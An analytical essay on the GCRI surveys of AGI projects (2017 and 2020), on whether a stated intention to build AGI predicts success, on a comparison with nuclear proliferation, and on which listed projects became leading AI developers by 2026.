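The one medium-sized project missing from the first list was Graphen, a private company. This is encouraging for anyone who cares mainly about big projects, but the corrected list is not complete either. The same organisation compiled it, working mostly in English and using the same rule about deep learning, so a large project that the rule excluded in 2017 would be missing from both lists.

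Better searching also changed what kind of field this appeared to be. The next table has all the projects coded by the 2020 rules.

| | Original 2017 list | Corrected 2017 list | 2020 list |
|---|---|---|---|
| All projects | 45 | 70 | 72 |
| In private corporations | 11 | 32 | 39 |
| In academic institutions | 20 | 21 | 15 |
| With open-source code | 25 | 32 | 33 |
| With humanitarian goals | 19 | 33 | 38 |
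| With intellectualist goals | 23 | 28 | 26 |
| With military connections | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| Active on safety | 13 | 16 | 18 |

The number of projects in private corporations rose from 11 to 39, but 21 of the 28 additional projects already existed in 2017 and Baum had missed them. The later search included Crunchbase, a list of companies, so it was likely to find more corporate projects. The fall in academic projects looks more real, because the wider search barely changed the 2017 figure. Several academic projects ended when their leaders retired or took other jobs. Some of the remaining leaders were quite senior, so Fitzgerald and colleagues expected more projects to end the same way.

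### The 72 projects of 2020

Of the 72 projects, 39 were in private corporations (not the same 39 as the additions), 15 in academic institutions, 6 in nonprofits, 6 in public corporations and 3 in government bodies, while 7 had no institution. These counts add up to 76 because four projects belonged to two types. OpenAI, for instance, was both a nonprofit and a private corporation.

The United States led 32 projects, China 5 and the United Kingdom 4. Australia, Canada, Russia and Switzerland led 3 each. The often-quoted figure of 37 countries includes partners, and only 23 led a project. The Human Brain Project consortium alone was present in 19 countries. Chinese organisations led or joined 9 projects, and 6 of those also involved the United States, which Fitzgerald and colleagues took as a sign of cooperation more than competition.

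Nine projects had identifiable military connections, mostly grants for basic research. The team confirmed that two projects had none. They could not tell for the other 61, though they thought many of these probably had none.

Thirty-eight projects said they wanted to benefit humanity, and 26 said they wanted to advance knowledge. Only three named profit as a goal, although 45 were in for-profit companies. Three corporate projects rejected profit as a goal. Others talked about selling AGI as a product but did not call profit their aim, so under the coding rules they did not count as seeking it.

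Eighteen projects were active on safety, 12 were moderate (they acknowledged safety issues but had no dedicated work on them) and 4 were dismissive. The team found nothing about safety for the other 38. Some of these may have been working on safety without publishing anything about it, so at most 38 ignored the subject.

Fitzgerald and colleagues describe three clusters: companies that say they want to benefit humanity and are active on safety, academic projects that pursue knowledge and are not active on safety, and small private companies that have a variety of goals and are not active on safety. Corporate and academic projects differ less on safety than these clusters suggest. Of the 42 purely corporate projects, 19 (45%) were active or moderate on safety, compared with 5 of the 13 purely academic ones (38%). If one more of those 13 had been active or moderate, the academic projects would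 have had the higher rate. The difference by stated goal is somewhat larger, though the numbers are still small: 11 of the 20 purely humanitarian projects had some engagement with safety, compared with 4 of the 11 purely intellectualist ones.

The team classed 30 projects as small and 23 as small-medium, so nearly three-quarters had the equivalent of about 15 full-time people or fewer, and some were one person's hobby. Another 13 were medium and two were medium-large. The four large ones were DeepMind, OpenAI, the Human Brain Project and Blue Brain. The scale barely distinguishes between the largest projects, since one with 50 people and one with 500 would get the same code. It also counts only the part of an organisation that works on AGI, which helps explain why Baidu and Tencent, both huge companies, have no project in the two highest bands.

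Many of the 72 projects were connected. Ben Goertzel led both OpenCog and SingularityNET. Henry Markram had started both Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project. A researcher who had worked on NARS created another entry, ANSNA, and Marcus Hutter of AIXI was on leave at DeepMind. Fitzgerald and colleagues saw this as evidence of a community working at least partly towards common goals. It also means that 72 overstates the number of independent competitors, which is the number the race models require. The projects new to the 2020 survey had fewer links than the rest, so the field looked less connected than in 2017.

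### Projects that nobody could see yet

Six of the projects on the corrected 2017 list had no public presence that year: Cognitive Science & Solutions, Core AI, DeepBrainz, Mind Simulation, Mindtrace and Olbrain. Their websites went up later but described an earlier start. Some may have deliberately kept quiet while they developed their technology, and others may simply have been slow to make a website. Baum could not have found these six. If we leave them out, he found 45 of 64 visible projects, or 70%.

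Fitzgerald and colleagues reasoned that if six projects were invisible in 2017, about six might also be invisible in 2020, which would bring the total to 78. This is a sensible but rough guess, because a count of six is consistent with a true average of anything from about two to thirteen, even if the field had not changed. The estimate is also more likely to be too low than too high, because the six include only projects that had revealed themselves by 2020. They leave out any company that stayed hidden longer or closed before announcing anything, and any secret government programme.

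### The policy conclusions

Both surveys end with advice for policymakers. Baum thought that the concentration of projects in the United States and its allies could simplify policy, since a few friendly governments would have jurisdiction over nearly all of them, including all the larger ones. Fitzgerald and colleagues repeated this in 2020. The claim about the larger projects holds only if Switzerland, a neutral country, counts as an ally, because two of the four largest were in Lausanne. Both surveys also include the caveat that open-source code weakens the argument, because once a project has published its code, someone in a country with no rules can continue the work.

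The rise in corporate projects led the 2020 team to call for more attention to how companies govern themselves and how governments regulate them. The team was particularly interested in what Baum had called "profit-R&D synergy", in which long-term research on AGI also makes money in the short term. Strong synergy would draw more companies into the field and give them more reason to resist restrictive regulation. The team found only hints of such synergy. More companies had entered the field since 2017, but growing interest in AI of every kind could alone explain the increase.

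For universities, they recommended review boards for risky research, but thought these would matter less if academic projects kept disappearing. They had found no large government project, so they also suggested that governments might matter more as regulators of AGI research than as builders of AGI. That conclusion depends on how complete and accurate the public record of government research is.

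Fitzgerald and colleagues were fairly hopeful about avoiding a dangerous race, because most of the projects were in friendly countries, many were connected to one another, and most of those with stated goals wanted to benefit humanity or advance knowledge. I would put the least weight on the goals, since two companies can both sincerely want to help humanity and still each be determined to build AGI first. Fitzgerald and colleagues also point out that one humanitarian project might want greater prosperity and another greater freedom or happiness, and that some projects might appear responsible in public while pursuing their own interests.

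### What the surveys could miss

Fitzgerald and colleagues acknowledged the limits of searching published sources in English and said that their coding was "fundamentally interpretive". They agreed with Goertzel's description of the AGI community as a "fuzzy set" and presented their results as one reading of the field, which others were welcome to check against the sources in the appendices. They suggested interviewing researchers to learn what the published statements left out.

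A later study of China suggests what an English-language search could miss. In *China's Advanced AI Research* (2022), Hannas, Chang and colleagues used Chinese-language sources to describe some 30 organisations working towards what they call "general AI". GCRI had found five projects led from China. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the later study used much broader criteria. It included laboratories that map the brain or connect it to computers, and it chose organisations for their standing, achievements and publications as well as for "declarations of intent". Some of the declarations also came too late for GCRI to include. Huawei formally entered the field in May 2021, and Alibaba's research academy announced its goal of building the world's leading AGI model that June.

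Horizon Robotics is harder to explain this way. This Beijing company, which makes chips for smart vehicles, set up a "General AI Lab" in Silicon Valley in 2018, and according to Hannas and colleagues, its job advertisements gave its mission as building AGI. It is not among GCRI's 72 projects, even though the lab opened in California within the three-year window. Either the search missed it or the team decided it did not qualify.

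The deep-learning rule was a bigger risk to the survey's findings than the language barrier. Fitzgerald and colleagues admitted that if AGI could come from deep learning, the field "would look substantially different" from the one they had described, with major consequences for policy. They proposed studying how likely this was and which projects had the capacity to build AGI, though they allowed that a small, poorly funded group might get there first by luck.

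### Later use, and later lists

Other researchers have mostly cited the surveys' totals. In *The risks associated with Artificial General Intelligence*, McLean, Read and colleagues (2021) respond to widespread scepticism about whether AGI will ever exist by citing Baum's 45 projects. The count shows that people were seriously trying to build AGI, which is a reason to study the risks, but it is not evidence that they would succeed. That figure was also out of date by then, because the 2020 survey had already appeared.

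*The whole brain architecture approach* (2021), a paper about building AGI by reference to the brain, uses the second survey more carefully. It gives the total as "at least 72" and notes that the number had hardly changed since 2017 and that most of the 15 new projects were in the private sector. Everitt and colleagues had earlier cited Baum's survey as a source on projects' attitudes to ethics and safety, rather than for its total.

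There seems to have been no third edition, and no comparable worldwide list from anyone else. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Artificial Intelligence* page still features the 2020 survey. The study of Chinese organisations is probably the closest to a successor, but it covers only one country, and its compilers described it as a "seed list" for a monitoring system they wanted the United States to build.

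Anthony Aguirre gives a much shorter list of eight companies that he says have "explicitly stated they intend to develop AGI", either in public or in reply to a questionnaire from the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that campaigns on AI risk. They are OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Zhipu AI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Even with eight names, this test is hard to apply consistently. According to the entry for Anthropic, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, dislikes the term AGI and has not explicitly said that he wants to build the "powerful AI" he talks about. Anthropic therefore does not meet the test, but including it was sensible because the list would have been less useful without it.

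Investors also keep lists of AGI projects. Radical Ventures' *the rise of the neolab* groups together new laboratories "pursuing general intelligence", including some founded by people who had left the leading developers, and puts their combined funding at $15 billion. A market map like this is useful for finding young, well-funded companies, but it is much less likely to include academic projects or hobbyists, and it isn't meant to record attitudes to safety.

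The best current information on capacity comes from databases that do not record intention. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, which the research group updated in November 2026, brings together data on revenue, funding, staff and computing power, most of which GCRI could not obtain in 2020. A regulator could use it to compare Anthropic's spending on computing with OpenAI's. It covers only the leading companies, though, so it would not help a regulator find another project like He4o.

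## From intending to build AGI to succeeding: how the inference works

Neither GCRI survey seems to state outright that groups intending to build AGI are more likely to succeed than other groups. In the main text of the 2020 edition, Fitzgerald and colleagues come closest when they write that narrow AI is less likely to transform the world, but this compares kinds of AI, not the groups that might build them. They also conclude that AGI projects "warrant ongoing attention" because the stakes are high. Neither the abstract of Baum's 2017 survey nor GCRI's summary of it makes the claim, and Fitzgerald and colleagues say that much of their text comes from the 2017 survey.

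The surveys list projects that are working towards AGI, and their policy advice rests on the assumption that this list is a guide to where AGI might come from. For example, Fitzgerald and colleagues expect international policy to be easier because most of the projects are in the United States and allied countries. Their reasoning holds only if AGI is likely to come from a project like the ones they found.

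A regulator can observe a group's stated intention and some of the work that follows, but not the intention itself. The assumption can therefore be tested only as the claim that groups that say they are trying to build AGI are more likely to build it than groups that don't.

### Recall, precision and lift

It is easy to confuse this with two other claims: that most groups that succeed will have declared the aim, and that most groups that declare the aim will succeed. Suppose that N groups work on AI and D of them declare that they are trying to build AGI. S groups succeed, and B of those had declared the aim beforehand. Then:

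- Recall = B/S, the share of successful groups that had declared the aim.
- Precision = B/D, the share of declared groups that succeed.
- Lift = (B/D) ÷ ((S − B)/(N − D)), how many times likelier success is for a declared group than for an undeclared one.

The inference assumes that lift is greater than 1. It doesn't require high precision or even high recall, as an example shows. The example's figure of 72 projects comes from GCRI's 2020 list, and all the other numbers are invented.

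| | Build AGI | Do not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared the aim | 4 | 68 | 72 |
| Did not declare it | 1 | 927 | 928 |
| All AI groups | 5 | 995 | 1,000 |

Precision is 4/72, or 5.6%, and recall is 4/5, or 80%. An undeclared group has a chance of 1 in 928, so the lift is about 52. (Epidemiologists call this ratio the relative risk. In data mining, "lift" usually compares the declared groups with all groups, which would give 11.)

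Nearly every declared project fails in this example, but a declaration is still strong evidence. A regulator with time to visit 72 groups could use the list to reach four of the five successful ones. A random selection of 72 groups from the whole industry would include an average of 0.36 of the five.

High recall alone does not show that declaring the aim predicts success. Suppose AGI becomes fashionable and 800 of the 1,000 groups declare the aim, including the same four winners. Recall is still 80%, but precision falls to 0.5% and lift to 1, so a declared group is no more likely to succeed than any other. Pointing out that all the leading developers said they were trying to build AGI is therefore not enough. We also need to know how many groups said the same and failed, and how many said nothing.

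Lift also depends on the total number of AI groups, which nobody knows. With the same declarations and winners, lift would be 7 if there were 200 groups instead of 1,000, and 552 if there were 10,000. But most of the extra 9,000 would probably be small firms that no regulator would have suspected anyway, so doing better than a random choice among them does little to show that a list is useful. A fairer comparison is with the groups a regulator might otherwise have watched, such as every company with very large amounts of computing power.

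When so few groups succeed, a single group can change all these figures substantially. If only three of the successful groups had declared their intention, instead of four, recall would have been 60% and lift about 20. If only the first group to reach AGI matters, recall will be either 0% or 100%.

The policy determines which of the three numbers matters. A law that applies only to declared AGI projects needs high recall, because it would not bind a project that succeeded without declaring the aim. Covert action against projects, which Barrett and Baum discuss, would need high precision, since in the example it would target 68 groups that would not have succeeded along with the four that would. A regulator deciding which groups to contact first needs only lift.

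### How the aim could help a group succeed

An intention to build AGI most directly affects a group's chance of success through its choice of research. A group that wants a general system has a reason to keep methods that work across many tasks and drop those that don't. A company whose customers pay it to detect credit-card fraud has no such reason, and may do better with a method that is useless for anything else. Groups differed in this way in 2020, when most of the field worked on narrow AI.

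But AGI may be too vague a goal to guide anyone's research. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) argues that a focus on AGI makes it harder for researchers to choose effective goals, partly because it creates an illusion of consensus about what they are trying to do. It recommends more specific engineering goals. If that is right, a company trying to build a program that can do all of a software engineer's job might make faster progress towards AGI than a company trying to build AGI. The paper is mainly about which goals are worth pursuing, though, and a goal can be bad for science but still steer a group towards general systems.

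Recruitment is another possible cause. People who want to build AGI may prefer to work with others who want the same, even for less money. Some of the careers that Fitzgerald and colleagues trace fit this pattern. Claes Strannegård moved from a project called Alice in Wonderland to another called Animats, and Paul Rosenbloom helped lead Soar before leading Sigma. All four projects were on GCRI's lists. Such moves keep experience within the field, but they may also lead new projects to reuse the same few ideas.

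A grand aim can also attract funding. According to Fitzgerald and colleagues, the European Commission gave the Human Brain Project large-scale support in the hope that a computer simulation of the brain could revive Europe's economy. A project that aimed only for a modest improvement in speech recognition probably wouldn't attract money for that reason.

The aim of building AGI may also help people persist. Doug Lenat founded Cyc in 1984, and it was still on the list in 2020. Peter Voss's project AGi3 builds on work by a company that dates from 2001. A firm with no interest in AGI would probably have found something easier to sell. But persistence improves a group's chances only if its approach can eventually work.

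### Other explanations for the same pattern

Even a lift of 52 would not show that the aim had helped anyone. Rich groups might be more likely both to declare it and to succeed. The imaginary example is consistent with this, if the 1,000 groups divide up as follows:

| | Declared: groups | of which succeed | Not declared: groups | of which succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | 32 | 4 | 8 | 1 |
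| Not rich | 40 | 0 | 920 | 0 |

Among rich groups, one in eight succeeds whether or not it declared the aim, and no group that isn't rich succeeds. Among groups with similar resources, then, declaring the aim makes no difference to the chance of success. The overall lift is 52 only because most of the rich groups declared it.

The list would be just as useful as before to a regulator who can't observe wealth, but one who could would do better to ignore declarations and watch the 40 rich groups, which include all five winners. The explanation matters more for policies that try to change what groups want. If the aim contributes nothing, persuading a rich company to give it up will not make the company less likely to build AGI.

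Comparing groups with similar resources is a sensible way to test whether aiming to build AGI helps a group succeed, but it can hide some of the aim's effect. If a company became rich because its aim attracted investors and good researchers, its wealth is part of that effect. To tell whether this happened, a researcher needs to know when the group adopted the aim and when the money arrived.

Dates also matter because groups may adopt the aim, or admit to it, only once success looks near. Levin and Maas (2020) argue that researchers may at some point understand the problem well enough to have a clear roadmap, so that an effort like the Manhattan Project could greatly shorten the remaining work. Governments that noticed this might suddenly change their attitude to openness and cooperation. A survey from a few years earlier would not have recorded their interest in AGI because it did not exist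 yet.

If two of the four declared winners in the example had announced the aim only in the final year, an earlier list would have had 70 names and two winners, giving a precision of 2.9%, a recall of 40% and a lift of 9. A check of a list's record should therefore use the declarations as they stood when the list came out. Otherwise, groups that declared later will make the method look better than it was. Groups might also become more secretive as they get close to success, which would make declarations least informative when they matter most.

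By contrast, anyone can put "AGI" on a website, which is a reason to expect the link to be weak. Fitzgerald and colleagues suggest that some of the 39 groups they kept off the main list for lack of visible AGI work may have used the term to attract attention, such as from search engines, which would mean that AGI had become a valuable brand. Adding 39 groups with no chance of success to the 72 in the example would reduce precision to 3.6% and lift to 32. Asking for some evidence of work, as GCRI did, therefore seems worthwhile.

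### Capacity, size and luck

Fitzgerald and colleagues call capacity "arguably more important" than size, but they do not compare it with intention. Capacity matters so much within a list of this kind because the projects on it are all supposed to have much the same aim. The aim therefore cannot distinguish DeepMind from a hobby project.

The researchers wanted to know each project's capacity for two reasons. It would indicate which projects were closest to building AGI and so might deserve more attention from policymakers, and it would reveal any cluster of evenly matched projects, which might race. Size was easier to estimate than capacity. If a project did not list its staff, the researchers looked for employees on LinkedIn, but LinkedIn does not show how much computing power a project has or whether its design will work.

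Size also matters because a large project can compete for scarce researchers and lobby governments. But it can overstate or understate a project's capacity to build AGI, since a team of fifty may be working on a design that will never be general and a team of five may have a good one. Fitzgerald and colleagues suggest that future work look at what each project has achieved so far and whether its technical approach is viable. Achievements seem more practical to assess, because a regulator can compare two systems' abilities without first settling how intelligence works.

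Large companies can also acquire capacity for AGI work quickly. Baum observed in 2017 that all six projects based in China were small, but that some belonged to organisations with the resources to expand them fast. In 2020, Amazon and Apple had no AGI project that GCRI could find. A ranking by AGI team size would have nearly missed them, even though they would have been near the top in what they could afford to do if they decided to pursue AGI.

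How much capacity matters depends on the kind of progress AGI requires. Barrett and Baum distinguish between "grind", the repeated use of established techniques, and "insight", an intellectual breakthrough that brings fast progress. If AGI needs mostly grind, the projects with the most money, computing power and staff should be the most likely to build it. If it needs an insight that can be implemented on ordinary hardware, a small, lucky group could build it first, as Fitzgerald and colleagues allow.

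Luck of this kind could matter overall even if it is very unlikely for any one project. The 2020 list had 30 small projects and four large ones. If each small project had a 0.1% chance of building AGI and each large one had a 5% chance, there would be a 3% chance that at least one small project succeeded and a 19% chance that at least one large one did. These probabilities are invented, but under them a regulator who ignored the small projects would have 30 fewer groups to watch and would be accepting a 3% chance that one of those groups builds AGI.

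### AGI that nobody set out to build

A group might also build AGI while trying to do something else. Let k be a group's chance of building AGI if it tries, and u its chance of building it unintentionally. Trying makes success k/u times as likely. If k is 5% and u is 0.1%, that ratio is 50. If u rises to 2.5%, the ratio falls to 2. More money and computing power could raise both k and u, so intention may matter less for a very capable company than for a weak one.

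The value of u could plausibly be large. A company that sells an AI assistant can usually attract more customers by making it useful for more tasks. It might add translation, then programming, then bookkeeping, each for its own commercial reasons, until few tasks remain after some years. This is more plausible if one method improves performance on many tasks at once, as deep learning had begun to do by 2020. GCRI's exclusion of undeclared deep-learning groups therefore risked lowering its survey's recall.

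AGI could also emerge unintentionally from research tools. A laboratory might build one program to write code, another to design experiments and a third to check results, only to speed up its ordinary work. Together, these programs could come to do most of the research needed to improve AI, even if nobody planned a single system that could do everything. Outsiders might not notice, and Barrett and Baum give the possibility of unnoticed development as one reason the risks are hard to assess.

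The definition of AGI affects how likely such accidents are. OpenAI's definition covers only economically valuable work, so a company could meet it by automating one profitable job after another. A definition that covers every human task is much harder to meet by accident, because some tasks make no money and a company would need another reason to automate them.

The main argument on the other side is cost. If the final stages require billions of dollars of computing power, whoever approves the spending will probably ask what the system is supposed to do. A board that pays for a system because it will be good at nearly everything has adopted the aim of building AGI, even if it doesn't use the term. On this view, truly accidental AGI is unlikely, and the more realistic problem is a company that forms the intention late and doesn't announce it. A survey of stated intentions would miss that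 company too, but an inspector who asked about its spending plans might find it.

### States that pursued nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons offer a longer record of who tried and who succeeded. *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation* (Singh and Way, 2004) divided the path to the bomb into stages. Other researchers have since adopted these stages, which they describe as exploring, pursuing and acquiring. *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (Bleek, 2017) counts countries at similar stages since the late 1930s. At least 31 countries explored the possibility of a nuclear weapons programme, 17 launched one and 10 acquired deliverable weapons. Another summary of Bleek's paper gives 16 programmes instead of 17. Such counts depend partly on judgement, and Bleek points out where other codings are plausible.

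| What the country did | Countries | Acquired weapons | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explored a programme | 31 | 10 | 32% |
| Launched a programme | 17 (or 16) | 10 | 59% (or 63%) |

Both precision figures are far higher than the 5.6% in the imaginary AGI example. Recall is 100% and the lift is infinite, because no country acquired the weapons without first launching a programme. Jo and Gartzke (2006), in *Codebook and Data Notes for “Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation”*, call a programme a "de facto precondition" for possession. None of the 14 countries that only explored the idea acquired the bomb, so evidence of serious work predicted acquisition much better than evidence of interest.

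Technical capacity alone was a weaker predictor that a country would build a nuclear bomb than a weapons programme was. Between 1939 and 2012, 31 countries developed the capacity to build a bomb, and only 10 of them did so. (The number of explorers is also 10, by coincidence.) Civilian nuclear power adds to a country's technical capacity but rarely leads to weapons. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, attributes this partly to politics. An energy programme makes other countries more likely to detect a parallel weapons programme and put pressure on the government, and it gives that government more to lose from sanctions.

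The best predictions seem to use both motive and capacity. Coles, Dalton and colleagues (2011), in *Utility of Social Modeling in Assessment of a State’s Propensity for Nuclear Proliferation*, built a statistical model for the US Department of Energy and assembled data on more than 150 countries from 1939 to 2000. They used one set of technical inputs, such as nuclear capability and access to fissile material, and one set of social and political inputs, such as leadership and domestic security. They then used each country's data from a past year to predict which of Singh and Way's categories it belonged to in that year. Using both sets of inputs gave better predictions than using either alone.

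This is only modest support for recording both the aims and the capacity of AGI projects. Coles and colleagues relied on expert judgement to set up the model, refined it after testing and admitted that it was not perfectly calibrated. They were also predicting how far a country had gone towards the bomb, not whether a country that tried would succeed. Narang (2017), in *Strategies of Nuclear Proliferation*, argues that a state's choice of strategy, such as sprinting for the bomb or keeping the option open, also affects its likelihood of success. Two AGI projects with the same aim could differ just as much in strategy, for example if one released products every few months and the other worked in secret until it had finished.

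The nuclear figures are not a good estimate for AGI, however. Bleek coded what governments did, while a survey of AGI projects relies heavily on what groups say. A nuclear weapons programme is also dangerous, since Robison found that the closer a state gets to acquiring the weapons, the greater the risk that another state will attack it. Few governments would run that risk for the sake of appearances, whereas a start-up may well gain investors by declaring an interest in AGI. A large budget for training general systems is probably the closest equivalent to a nuclear programme, and a mission statement may be equivalent to something weaker than exploration.

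The perfect recall doesn't transfer to AGI either. A company might build AGI while trying to make a better assistant, whereas nobody assembles a nuclear warhead while trying to make a better power station. Miller's explanation of why most energy programmes are harmless also depends on decades of outside monitoring and the threat of sanctions. A company with large data centres faces nothing comparable if it decides to work on AGI.

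The causes of failure also differ. Countries abandoned nuclear programmes for many reasons, including foreign pressure and changes of government, even though everyone knew after 1945 that a bomb could work. An AGI project can have unlimited time and freedom and still fail because its design is wrong. The precision of 59% therefore reflects politics at least as much as technical difficulty, and the corresponding figure for AGI could be far lower. The comparison would become closer if the clear roadmap that Levin and Maas describe ever appeared, since a government that then started a huge AGI programme would have good reason to think its method would work.

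## What became of the projects on the lists

Before checking whether the projects on GCRI's 2020 list did better than other groups, we have to decide what counts as success, because there is no agreed point at which AGI has been achieved. A list of nuclear programmes is fairly easy to score, since a country either has a deliverable nuclear weapon or it doesn't.

### Does AGI already exist?

OpenAI released a model called GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called the release the beginning of an "AGI era" and said he personally thought AGI was here. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip-maker Nvidia, said AGI had arrived. A week after the release, the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out that neither man had named a definition or a test, and compared Astra with the tests that researchers have proposed. The society represents the research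 community whose conference papers and journal GCRI had searched for projects.

ARC-AGI-3 requires an AI to explore unfamiliar environments and work out the goal of each without written instructions. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with software that let it keep its reasoning from one step to the next. It needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of the levels. But the makers of ARC-AGI-3 say that even a perfect score would not prove that a system is an AGI. Older proposed tests of AGI are quite different. Steve Wozniak's coffee test requires a machine to walk into an unfamiliar house and make coffee, which no chatbot can do without a body. Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage proposed ten varied tasks and said that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality.

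The AGI Society also asks which system is supposed to be the AGI. Within days of the two statements, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. An internal model stronger than Astra generated the proof, and Astra formalised and checked it. When abilities are spread across two models, neither has been shown to have all of them. This matters less for a survey of projects, since both models belong to OpenAI.

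Experts disagree even when looking at the same system. Musser interviewed several of them that September for *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, an article in *Scientific American*. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, argued that generality and level of ability are separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but not very good. On this view, AGI arrived years ago. Joscha Bach replied that a truly intelligent system would learn much better than people do from much less reading. Ben Goertzel had been using Astra and found that it did only things he could do himself, but faster. Both sceptics led projects on GCRI's lists, Bach with MicroPsi in 2017 and Goertzel with OpenCog and SingularityNET, so they may be measuring Astra against what they had hoped to build.

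A more useful test of the 2020 list than whether its projects have built AGI is whether it included the groups that now develop the leading general-purpose models. A regulator in 2020 would most have wanted to know about those groups, whatever we call their products. Knowing who has built AGI would not help a regulator much in judging whether the list was worth having. If Agüera y Arcas is right, several companies had built it before GCRI finished its second survey, so the 2020 list cannot be tested as a forecast. If Bach is right, the list's precision so far is zero, because nobody has built AGI.

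### The leading developers in November 2026

Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models independently of their developers, combines nine sets of tests into one score, the Intelligence Index. Office work, coding, science and general knowledge each make up a quarter of it. About 60% of the score depends on questions or answers that the testers keep private, so they are less likely to be in a model's training data. The index measures how good each company's available models are, not how close they are to AGI. It contains no physical tasks and covers only models that outsiders can test, which excludes the internal model behind OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work.

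Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had the three best models in mid-November, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). These three companies are the successes in the main test below.

The next table adds four other developers whose scores Artificial Analysis reported in October and November. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives the order of the top two, and its *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026) gives Meta's score.

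| Developer | Model | Score | Founded | On the 2020 list? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | Highest | 2021 | Too late |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 62 | 2015 | Yes |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | 61 | 1998 | Yes, through DeepMind |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 46 | 2023 | Too late |
| Meta (Facebook) | Muse Wonder | 44 | 2004 | Yes, through CommAI |
| DeepSeek | V4.1 Flash | 33 | 2023 | Too late |
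| Zhipu AI | GLM-5.3 | 32 | 2019 | No |

Another ranking has a different winner but singles out the same three companies. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested models on 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, biology and finance. They ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first, called Fable 5.2 smart but expensive, and considered Gemini 4 Neon much improved but still overrated.

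Aguirre's list of eight companies would not work as the measure of success, because he chose them for saying they intend to build AGI. Using the list would make stated intention appear to predict success, whatever had happened.

### The four largest projects

GCRI rated four projects as large in 2020. Two of them, OpenAI and DeepMind, are now among the three leaders. In April 2023 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced that DeepMind would merge with its sister laboratory, Google Brain, to form Google DeepMind, which now makes the Gemini models.

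The other two were the brain-research projects in Lausanne. The Human Brain Project finished in September 2023, when its ten years of European funding ended. EPFL, the university that hosted Blue Brain, closed that project in December 2024. Both left behind data, software and digital models of brain tissue that neuroscientists still use, but neither produced a general-purpose AI.

The two brain projects were on the list because Fitzgerald and colleagues counted a working computer copy of a brain as a type of AGI. That definition is reasonable, but it meant that half of the large projects were trying to understand an existing intelligence in detail, while OpenAI and DeepMind were trying to make a new one by any method that worked. A regulator ranking the projects by staff numbers would have had no reason to prefer either pair.

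### Some of the other 68

None of the smaller projects became a leading developer. Their fates varied, but a few of the better-known projects show the main patterns.

Uber AI Labs closed first. Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, told staff in May 2020 that the company was winding it down during the pandemic. The laboratory had closed before GCRI began its main search, but GCRI still listed it because it included projects that had been active at any time since 2018. In April 2022, Intrinsic, a robotics company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, bought Vicarious, one of only two projects that GCRI rated medium-large. Some of Vicarious's researchers went to DeepMind.

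Microsoft Research AI was the other medium-large project. Microsoft has benefited greatly from advanced AI, mostly by investing in OpenAI, another project on the list. It invested $1 billion in 2019 and much more later. In November 2025 it set up its own superintelligence team under Mustafa Suleyman, one of DeepMind's founders. A regulator who had contacted Microsoft in 2020 because of its research group would have reached an important company, but the research group was not the main reason it was important.

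The same is true of Facebook. Its listed project, CommAI, was a small research effort to teach machines general skills through communication. Meta, as Facebook's parent is now called, gets its current models from Meta Superintelligence Labs, which it created in 2025. So Facebook counts as a hit if we count companies and as a miss if we count projects. The survey lists projects, but a law would normally apply to companies, so both counts appear below.

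Baidu and Tencent released chatbots in 2023 and still develop large language models. Both are serious AI companies, but neither is among the top three.

Some of the older projects carried on. Numenta, the company behind HTM, started the Thousand Brains Project in 2024 to develop its theory of the brain into a new kind of AI. OpenCog's developers have been rebuilding their system as OpenCog Hyperon. Musser reports that Goertzel, who leads OpenCog, now speeds up his work with a model from OpenAI, another project on the list.

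Projects on the earlier list also show that a promising approach wasn't enough to keep a project going independently. Real AI, a private company in Hong Kong, worked on the premise that deep learning could scale up to AGI. Large language models have since made that premise look very plausible. Fitzgerald and colleagues found no sign of activity at Real AI in 2018–2020 and dropped it. Maluuba, a Montreal company, said it wanted to solve AGI through language, some years before large language models showed the promise of that approach. Microsoft acquired it in 2017.

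### The groups that the list left out

Google Brain, which GCRI excluded as too focused on narrow AI, is the most important omission. In 2017, three years before the survey, its researchers and colleagues elsewhere in Google wrote *Attention Is All You Need*, which introduced the transformer. A transformer is a neural network that processes text by working out how much each word should influence the interpretation of the others. Nearly all large language models use some version of it, including OpenAI's GPT ("generative pre-trained transformer") models.

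"Attention Is All You Need" introduced the transformer mainly as a way to improve machine translation. This is a good example of the accidental route to AGI, or at least of its first stage, because it was groups with a much broader declared aim, OpenAI above all, that saw how far the discovery could go. A list of declared AGI projects therefore included the company that would make the most of the transformer but not Google Brain, the laboratory that did much to invent it. The omission would have made little difference to a regulator, since a letter to Google about DeepMind would have reached the right company.

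GCRI also searched carefully at seven other large companies and found no AGI project. None of the seven leads today, but several did not stay out of the field:

- Alibaba had five laboratories for narrow tasks such as speech, vision and city management. Its research academy adopted an AGI goal in June 2021, less than a year after GCRI's search, and in February 2025 its chief executive, Eddie Wu, declared AGI the whole company's primary objective. It now makes the widely used Qwen models.
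- Amazon's AI group had no visible interest in AGI, though the company had given OpenAI free computing. In 2023 it named a division after AGI and began investing in Anthropic. The next year it hired the founders of Covariant, a robotics start-up that GCRI had also examined and left out.
- Apple, according to the survey, had a reputation for weaker AI because its privacy rules denied it training data. In January 2026 Apple and Google announced that Apple's next models would be based on Gemini.
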